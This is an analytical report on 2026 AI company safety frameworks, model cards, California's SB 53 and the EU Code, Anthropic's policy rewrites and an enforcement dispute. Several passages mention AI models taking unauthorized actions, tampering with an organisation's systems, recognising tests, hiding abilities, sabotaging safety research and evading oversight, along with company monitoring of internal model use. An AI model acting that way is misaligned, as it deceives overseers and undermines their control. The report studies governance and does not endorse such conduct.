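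Google has split its reporting between model cards and separate safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page describes the model cards as summaries and directs readers to the safety reports for full results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) begins with the same sentence about "essential information" as the criticised card of April 2025. Anyone who compared only these two cards would underestimate how much Google now publishes.

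The separate reports contain some of the reasoning behind the "reference scenarios" that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework left unexplained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* explains that the company built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. It admits that the company's estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. In this case, detail moved from a framework to a report on a particular model, but the report still does not give readers a threshold they could apply themselves.

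It is harder to check whether Google's cards now arrive on time, because the date Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists for each card, such as 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the date of its latest update. A card published three weeks late would look the same as one published on time and revised three weeks later.

xAI had no card for Grok 4 at its launch, so any later document is an improvement. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company assesses malicious use and loss of control. It also tests three dangerous capabilities (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and describes its methods and results for each. The card for its next major model has a different emphasis. The "primary purpose" of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful.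 That purpose is closer to a product guide than to a safety report.

### Text written for the law

Under the heading "Usage Policy and support" in its September 2026 card, Anthropic explains that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The equivalent passage in the May 2025 card was two sentences about prohibited uses. Elsewhere in the introduction, the 2026 card adds several short statements that closely match the basic items SB 53 requires in every model report.

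| Item in SB 53 | Introduction to the May 2025 card | Introduction to the September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| A way to contact the company | Not included | A link to the support page |
| Languages | Not included | Multilingual, with quality that varies by language |
| Types of output | Not included | Text only |
| Release date | Month, on the cover | Exact date, on the cover |
| Restrictions on use | A link to the Usage Policy | A link to the Usage Policy, with a mention of high-risk uses |

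Anthropic doesn't say why it added these lines, but there is no other obvious reason for a 210-page technical document to explain how to reach customer support. Another new sentence identifies Anthropic Ireland as the provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area, which matters mainly to European regulators. Together, these additions take up less than a page.

The compliance framework has had more influence on the chapters about risk. Anthropic now rates cyberattacks on two tiers from that framework and places Mythos 5.1 in the lower one, though "getting closer" to the upper. The framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers but SB 53 doesn't. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the upper tier's range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy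 and used simulated people. European rules are a likely reason for the threshold, and without it readers would have had no standard for judging that score.

The legal connection is less direct for xAI. The company ran the capability tests for Grok 4.20 under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which states that it complies with the California act. The inclusion of harmful manipulation again suggests the influence of European rules. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* adds that the model isn't intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine or law without human oversight. Such statements would help meet SB 53's requirement to describe intended uses and restrictions, but companies have long included them to limit ordinary legal liability.

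Google gave a commercial reason for a similar change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published three months after the EU duties began, has more information about training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards. The company hoped the additions would help developers. The AI Act also requires providers to give such information to businesses that build on their models, so both explanations may be true. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions its voluntary Preparedness Framework but neither law. The omission is weak evidence that the laws didn't affect the card, because SB 53 doesn't require a model report to mention the act.

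## Separate compliance frameworks, December 2025 to mid-2026

In November 2025, the leading American developers still had one safety framework each. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, lists one document besides the EU Code for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic added a second document in December 2025, and OpenAI did so in May 2026.

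The split matters because SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company can therefore largely decide which of its promises the state can enforce by choosing which document serves as its framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

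Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, would describe what the company considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The phrase "otherwise differs" allows the voluntary policy to leave out things the law covers.

As of July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on the company's commitments, lists the risks covered by its compliance framework and its voluntary policy. Both cover chemical and biological weapons and models that act against their operators. Only the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation. Only the voluntary policy covers automated research, such as AI that develops better AI. Anthropic's December 2025 summary of the compliance framework didn't mention manipulation, so the company probably added it later,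 with the EU Code in mind.

The voluntary policy is more specific than the compliance framework about who makes decisions and who checks them. It names the executives who must approve each risk report. The February 2026 version also has a section on external review, with separate headings for how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. The compliance framework covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, neither of which has its own section in the voluntary policy. It is also more useful on cyberattacks, because its two tiers gave readers of the September 2026 system card a standard for judging Claude Mythos 5.1.

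When Anthropic first published a compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy, the voluntary policy contained the firmer commitment on safeguards. It still committed the company to pause training if the required security wasn't ready. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework mentions capability tiers and an "approach to mitigations", but no pause.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law directly ensures this only for commitments in the compliance framework. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, though it did so openly.

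### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could start fining model providers. The trade publication CIO Dive noted that OpenAI had signed the EU Code the previous summer.

OpenAI wrote that it designed the document "to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The document is OpenAI's complete framework in California, but under the EU Code it is the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework.

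METR's (2025) template for a framework under the EU Code has a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers." OpenAI's public summary covers many of the same topics in a similar order, but it doesn't estimate when a model might reach the next tier. OpenAI may have given the AI Office such estimates in the longer text.

The Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside the new document. OpenAI called it "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The table compares how the two documents treat the same subjects.

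| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More specific | Firmer promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, other kinds of loss of control, and manipulation | Preparedness, though it covers fewer risks | Preparedness |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, with a measured rate of progress for self-improvement | Three tiers, with loss of control judged against human experts | Equal on biology and cyberattacks, Preparedness on self-improvement | Equal |
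| Safeguards | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels | Preparedness | Preparedness |
| Decision authority | Advisory group, leadership and a board committee, each with a stated role | Names the responsible legal entities and refers to the Preparedness Framework for details | Preparedness | Preparedness |
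| External testing | "Will" involve outsiders if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available | "May" seek outside input | Equal | Preparedness |
| Security | Illustrative list of controls | Named certifications and current controls | Governance | Equal |
| Incident response | No section | A response plan, from detection to reporting | Governance | Governance |

OpenAI copied its voluntary thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks into the compliance framework almost word for word. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons is the old High threshold, including its comparison with 2021 tools. Tier 3 for cyberattacks is the Critical threshold that OpenAI later applied to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's lawyers evidently accepted some wording that is more exact than SB 53 requires and that the state could use against the company.

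OpenAI's compliance framework doesn't tie any tier to a particular safeguard, which limits what its thresholds commit the company to do. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk", but it doesn't promise to halt development. Critics had found similar wording in the Preparedness Framework too weak.

The compliance framework gives even less detail on manipulation, one of its four risks. OpenAI sets no tiers for it and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A count of topics would show that OpenAI had restored a risk it dropped in 2025, but the new text doesn't specify the level of ability at which OpenAI would act.

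The firm deadlines in OpenAI's compliance framework closely follow legal duties. OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, under conditions that refer to the EU Code. The wording is looser where the law gives the company a choice. For example, OpenAI estimates risks using its tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed".

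OpenAI's public Californian framework is weaker on outside testing than the EU Code's provisions on independent evaluators. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The company probably has a stricter procedure for Europe, but it hasn't included it in the Californian framework.

OpenAI also says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". This information would help readers judge a release decision, but system cards have rarely included it, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it.

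The compliance framework is stricter about competitors than the Preparedness Framework, at least on paper, because it has no competitor clause. The difference is small, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can adjust them without such a clause.

OpenAI hasn't separated the two documents completely. Its compliance framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI approves deployments. A regulator could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of OpenAI's legal framework, and OpenAI could reply that it was only telling readers where to look.

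### OpenAI's position from January to May 2026

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026, and OpenAI probably relied on its Preparedness Framework until May. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither the Frontier Governance Framework nor the May announcement mentions an earlier compliance document or says which text OpenAI had used until then. In April, Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's compliance framework in a footnote to its own framework, but cited only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI.

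If the Preparedness Framework served as OpenAI's compliance framework for those five months, the state could have penalized OpenAI for breaking any promise in it, including the one to halt development at Critical. In May, OpenAI moved its legal obligations to a document without that promise. The move did not require deleting anything from the Preparedness Framework, so anyone comparing only its versions would miss the change.

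There is also an innocent reason for writing a new document. The Preparedness Framework has no section on incident response, one of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may have filled such gaps with other published policies, but a single document written around the law would be easier for regulators to use.

### Companies with one public framework

| Company | Framework serving for SB 53 | Published | Number of documents |
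|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Two |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 31 December 2025, rewritten 30 June 2026 | One |
| Meta | Apparently the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April 2026 | One |
| Google | Apparently the Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | One public document |
| OpenAI | Probably the Preparedness Framework, then the Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Two |
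| Microsoft and Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

xAI was the most explicit of the companies with one framework. In the December text, xAI states that the document "complies with" the Californian act and copies the statutory definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It also says that the company reviews risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model extensively in-house, which is another of the act's ten subjects. A disclosure about training data, required by a different Californian law, follows at the end. Despite its legal purpose, the document kept both numerical limits from August 2025, on answers to dangerous biology and chemistry questions and on lying.

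Six months later xAI rewrote the framework in the vocabulary of the EU Code. Some promises became firmer. xAI will now conduct a full risk assessment at least once a year, and "will only proceed" with a model if it judges the risks acceptable. It also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and named the security standards it follows. But it removed both numerical limits from the sections on risk, and its promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable is hard to break if it doesn't say what is acceptable. It also removed the list of steps in developing a weapon at which filters block help, and the names of the organisations that helped identify those steps.

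Several sentences in the June text match, word for word, sentences in OpenAI's compliance framework, published a month earlier. Both companies write that they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document contains such tiers for at least most of its risks, but xAI's sections on risk contain none. xAI probably copied OpenAI, though both companies may have used the same template. Either way, the sentence isn't good evidence that xAI had defined its own tiers.

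Google DeepMind revised its existing framework in April 2026 without mentioning SB 53 in the overview or governance section. It mainly added "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google DeepMind can't rule out them undermining human control. The biological threshold keeps its vague wording from September 2025.

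In its one-paragraph section on governance, Google DeepMind says responsibilities for risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The EU Code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asks signatories to "clearly define, assign and document" such responsibilities "across all organizational levels". Google DeepMind is in effect reporting that it has met the requirement, but it doesn't say who is responsible for anything.

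Meta's framework is far more informative on this point, making the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for assigning risk levels and approving deployments. SB 53 clearly influenced the document, though Meta doesn't label it a compliance framework. Meta counts a model as frontier if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the figure used in the act, or if it is especially capable in one of the risk areas. As the act requires, Meta also plans to send summaries of risks from internal use to "relevant authorities", give reasons for redactions and publish a justification when it changes the framework.

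Much of the other detail goes beyond what the act requires. Meta will examine a model more closely for loss of control if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Its test for a substantial acceleration in AI progress is that models master new benchmarks within six months of their release, across several fields and at least twice in each within 18 months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both struggled to define this threshold, and outsiders could check Meta's version. Some of Meta's other numbers are less useful. For example, one illustrative limit is a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI used, but Meta says it may revise the figure.

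Meta's commitments became looser in one respect and stricter in another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the earlier framework's three levels as "release", "do not release" and "stop development". In April 2026, Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, so it can continue development if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. But more models should now reach the upper levels, because in most cases a model only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

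Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, estimate that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon have voluntary frameworks, but it is unclear whether either has written a separate one for California.

### Legal caution or protection for voluntary policies

Companies may use two documents to limit their liability, putting the legal minimum in the text that the state can enforce and keeping more ambitious promises in a text they call voluntary. The law firm ZwillGen warned developers that misleading statements could now bring civil liability, but advised them to compile their policies into one "unified" framework.

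OpenAI's documents fit this explanation well. The company says it aims to meet baseline requirements, its legal department oversees updates, and the promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary text. The copied thresholds fit less well, because a company that cared only about liability would have made them vaguer.

The split could also protect voluntary policies. If a company had only one framework, its lawyers would have to approve every sentence, and they might remove a promise to halt development. With a separate compliance document, the safety team can keep a promise that the company intends to honour but doesn't want to defend in court. OpenAI kept its halt promise in the Preparedness Framework, while xAI dropped its numerical limits when it rewrote its only framework in regulatory language. Meta is a partial counterexample, because its single framework became much more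 detailed under SB 53, although it no longer uses the word "Stop".

These comparisons are weak evidence about motive, because the companies differed in many ways before the law. xAI's numerical limits were already lax, and Meta was replacing a framework that was more than a year old. Both explanations also predict that companies would at first have a cautious compliance text beside a more demanding voluntary one.

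Separate compliance frameworks may give companies less legal protection than they hope. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could also be liable under the act's ban on false statements if it falsely claimed to have halted work on a dangerous model, even if breaking the promise to halt carried no penalty.

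Later changes to the voluntary policies are better evidence of why companies separated their documents. A company that did so to protect an ambitious policy should keep that policy more demanding than the law and report whether it complies. A company that mainly wanted to limit liability has less reason to do either, and it can weaken a voluntary policy without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for changes to a statutory framework. Anthropic loosened several promises in its voluntary policy less than ten weeks after publishing its compliance framework. This counts against the protective explanation in Anthropic's case, although the company published the new policy with a log of changes.

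## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the move from promises to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The old version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), began with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no equivalent. Anthropic instead committed to publishing regular assessments of the risks it was taking and its reasons for taking them.

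### What version 3.0 removed and added

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment, with exceptions | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Standards tied to capability thresholds | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
| Account of risks | Key information about tests and deployments | A report on the whole company every three to six months |
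| Plans | Non-binding descriptions | A roadmap of non-binding goals, which Anthropic grades in public |
| Outside review | A yearly check on procedure | The same check, plus a review of the reasoning in some risk reports |

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for all developers. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research have security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, which it could do without reaching any particular level.

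Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the AI Safety Levels only as labels for safeguards that the company already uses. Anthropic stopped defining future levels because it had found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor cannot make that argument, which is when a company would be most tempted to compromise on safety. In 2024 a competitor's conduct could excuse Anthropic from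 its pause commitment, whereas the current promises apply only if competitors are in one of these two positions to begin with.

Anthropic's roadmap goals can be specific even though they are non-binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It gave a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Few promises in any company's framework have a date, a comparison group and a stated level of confidence. But Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", and it judged for itself whether it had met this one.

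The rules on risk reports are firmer. Anthropic may redact a report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons it doesn't list. If a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must have an outside expert review it. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

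### The automated-research threshold

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the entry-level threshold and the affirmative case requirement.

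The 2026 policy kept the higher threshold and its numerical definition, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but the new passage binds Anthropic to much less than the old one did. In the column beside the threshold, Anthropic writes that it "will" log all critical development activities, have AI search the logs for threats, and systematically test its models for alignment. However, a footnote describes this column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and several of them are roadmap goals.

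Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an even more detailed definition. Anthropic's models can now meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- They could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate, and automation has plausibly caused much of the increase.

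As in the 2024 policy, doubling means fitting two years' gains into one, so a normal yearly gain of ninefold would become 81-fold. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The July revision explicitly excluded one case. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady, then AI has doubled the pace. The threshold still isn't met, because the slowdown and the speedup from AI might go on cancelling out. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

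Outsiders would find the new definition harder to apply than the old one, even though it includes more figures. They would need Anthropic's measure of capabilities, its estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, and its view of what caused the difference.

### Revisions from April to July

Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic still meant to pause in cases that the policy didn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued in April, clarified that the company could do so. In the July wording, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. An outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company only has to consider pausing.

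Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 replaced the threshold for novel biological weapons and narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model between reports.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public report. It also requires the company to share the full text with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Sharing the text with fewer employees weakens an internal check, because the policy relies on those who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic had also weakened another check by then, replacing version 3.0's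 promise of feedback from "separate internal reviewers" with a promise of "comprehensive internal feedback".

### What the August 2026 risk report disclosed

Unlike most system cards, the August risk report covers unreleased models, two successors to Claude Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff already relied heavily on the stronger one, "Model 2", to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing recent security incidents involving its own models.

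More than 60 pages of the report are about models that might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims and gives a rough likelihood for most of them. It thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's low risk rating depends much more on the models being well behaved than on the company's ability to contain them.

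The report also has an appendix that describes how Anthropic monitors the use of models inside the company, how it tests that monitoring, and what the monitoring's limitations are. Another section contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic lists ways its conclusions could be wrong, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

All this is close to the affirmative case that version 3.0 stopped requiring, and in some ways it probably goes further. But the old policy made that case a condition Anthropic had to meet once a model crossed the threshold. Now the company publishes its reasoning on a schedule, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is good enough.

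Risk reports must also describe where safeguards departed from the previous report. This rule probably helps explain why Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off on contractor platforms. Version 2.2 had no regular report in which such a correction would have been expected.

### Redactions and outside review

The passage on automated research shows how a precise statement can still mislead. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

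METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but readers could not have guessed how close the number was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. The evaluators also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

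METR's access and independence varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's terms for a full external review would not allow a veto, but those terms were not yet compulsory because Anthropic had not determined that any model met the automated-research threshold.

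For its November work on automated research, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, a competitive concern that would exist without SB 53. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe many of them, so readers knew roughly what they were missing.

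### The threshold in November 2026

Five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the determination in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it had based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the July definition allows Anthropic to rely on expectations as well as observations.

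The rule on external review is harder to apply because it covers reports on a "highly capable" *model* that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has determined that its rate of progress meets the definition, but not that any existing model does. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next report doesn't need a full external review, although skipping that review would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

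Like AI laws, securities law produces disclosure, because it penalises companies for misleading investors. Anthropic revised its description of this risk twice within about two weeks of first filing the prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards for a model that dramatically accelerated research, and would have had to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3.4, the direct consequences are mostly plans and reports. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications".

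Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (30 November 2026). This was its second known pause that autumn. In September, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that the company was suspending some training and evaluations.

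These pauses are good evidence that a company can act cautiously without promising to, but weaker evidence that the promise was unnecessary. A halt to general releases doesn't stop staff from using new models, and the risk from automated research arises mainly from internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

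### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

The main reason Anthropic gave in version 3.0 was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

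Another reason for the change was that firm promises might have been impossible to keep. Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee the safety of very advanced AI by itself, and that nobody could yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards such models would need.

The old rules required a company to stop when a model crossed a threshold, which also gave it a strong reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it, especially when the decision was as subjective as the one on Opus 4.6. Removing that consequence makes it easier to answer honestly. Anthropic's determination in November fits this argument, because the company declared the threshold met based on forecasts when it could have waited for clearer results.

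Version 3.0 does not list legal liability among its reasons, and it mentions SB 53 only in a footnote about the definition of catastrophic risk. Few companies would disclose such a motive, so the omission is weak evidence that liability played no part. But Anthropic had already moved its Californian obligations into a separate compliance document, so California probably could not have penalised it for breaking the old pause commitment. Deleting that commitment would mainly have protected the company against claims that it had misdescribed its own compliance.

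*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the rewrite, suggests a different connection with the law. One original hope was that governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation, which did not require the commitments to be "ironclad". By 2026 California, New York and the EU had all drawn on company frameworks, so that hope was partly fulfilled and voluntary promises were less needed for this purpose.

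### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". An older critique on the Alignment Forum, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had argued that Anthropic had promised less than people thought. It described Anthropic's presentation as misleading because the policy never strictly required a pause, and it expressed doubt that the company would pause in practice.

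Readers also disagreed about this after the rewrite. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The participant conceded that the description didn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals continued.

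Mowshowitz's charge is mostly fair. Version 2.2 stated its commitment in the opening sentence but put an exception in a footnote, which was a poor warning to anyone relying on the commitment. Anthropic did follow its procedure for changing the policy, and it withdrew the promise openly, before any known case in which it would have had to pause. That is better than breaking the promise in secret, but it is little comfort to people who valued the promise because it was supposed to hold under intense competition.

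GovAI preferred honesty about constraints, but said its overall verdict would depend on how Anthropic implemented the new policy and how other companies reacted. Anthropic's implementation has been mixed. It has published long reports, admitted a serious failure and given METR unusual access, but in August the public text left out the most important uncertainty about automated research.

### Pause commitments and risk reports at other companies

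Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. The companies' texts support this finding to different degrees.

| Company | Change | Date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level | April 2026 | Strong |
| Google DeepMind | Deleted a sentence saying its response "may involve" putting development on hold | September 2025 | Moderate, since the sentence was already discretionary |
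| OpenAI | Left its promise to halt development out of the new compliance framework | May 2026 | Weak, since the voluntary framework still contains it |

GovAI had feared that rivals would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. Meta's change came six weeks later, which fits that fear, but Meta had probably begun preparing a framework of that length before February. Google DeepMind's change came five months before Anthropic's, so it wasn't a reaction. All four companies faced similar competitive pressure, which could explain why they moved in the same direction even if none of the others copied Anthropic. International Business Times reported that OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 over critical cybersecurity risks, which is consistent with OpenAI's remaining promise.

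Anthropic's rivals have been slower to copy its risk report. Google DeepMind's safety reports come closest, but each covers a particular model. OpenAI, xAI and Meta have promised periodic reviews or summaries, but none has promised to publish a regular company-wide risk assessment that explains why it is proceeding. Where these companies weakened a promise to pause, they therefore gave readers less in return than Anthropic did.

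## The first enforcement disputes and official guidance in 2026

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation depended on how one clause in the company's Preparedness Framework was interpreted. By November, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over how it tested its models and what it told the public about safety, and state officials wanted to set minimum standards themselves.

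### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that rating, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

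The Midas Project read the framework to mean that the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The quoted words come from the model's system card. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant. It said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

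Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the safeguards' purpose, because a model that can work alone for days has more opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI explained this condition only when it released the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand.

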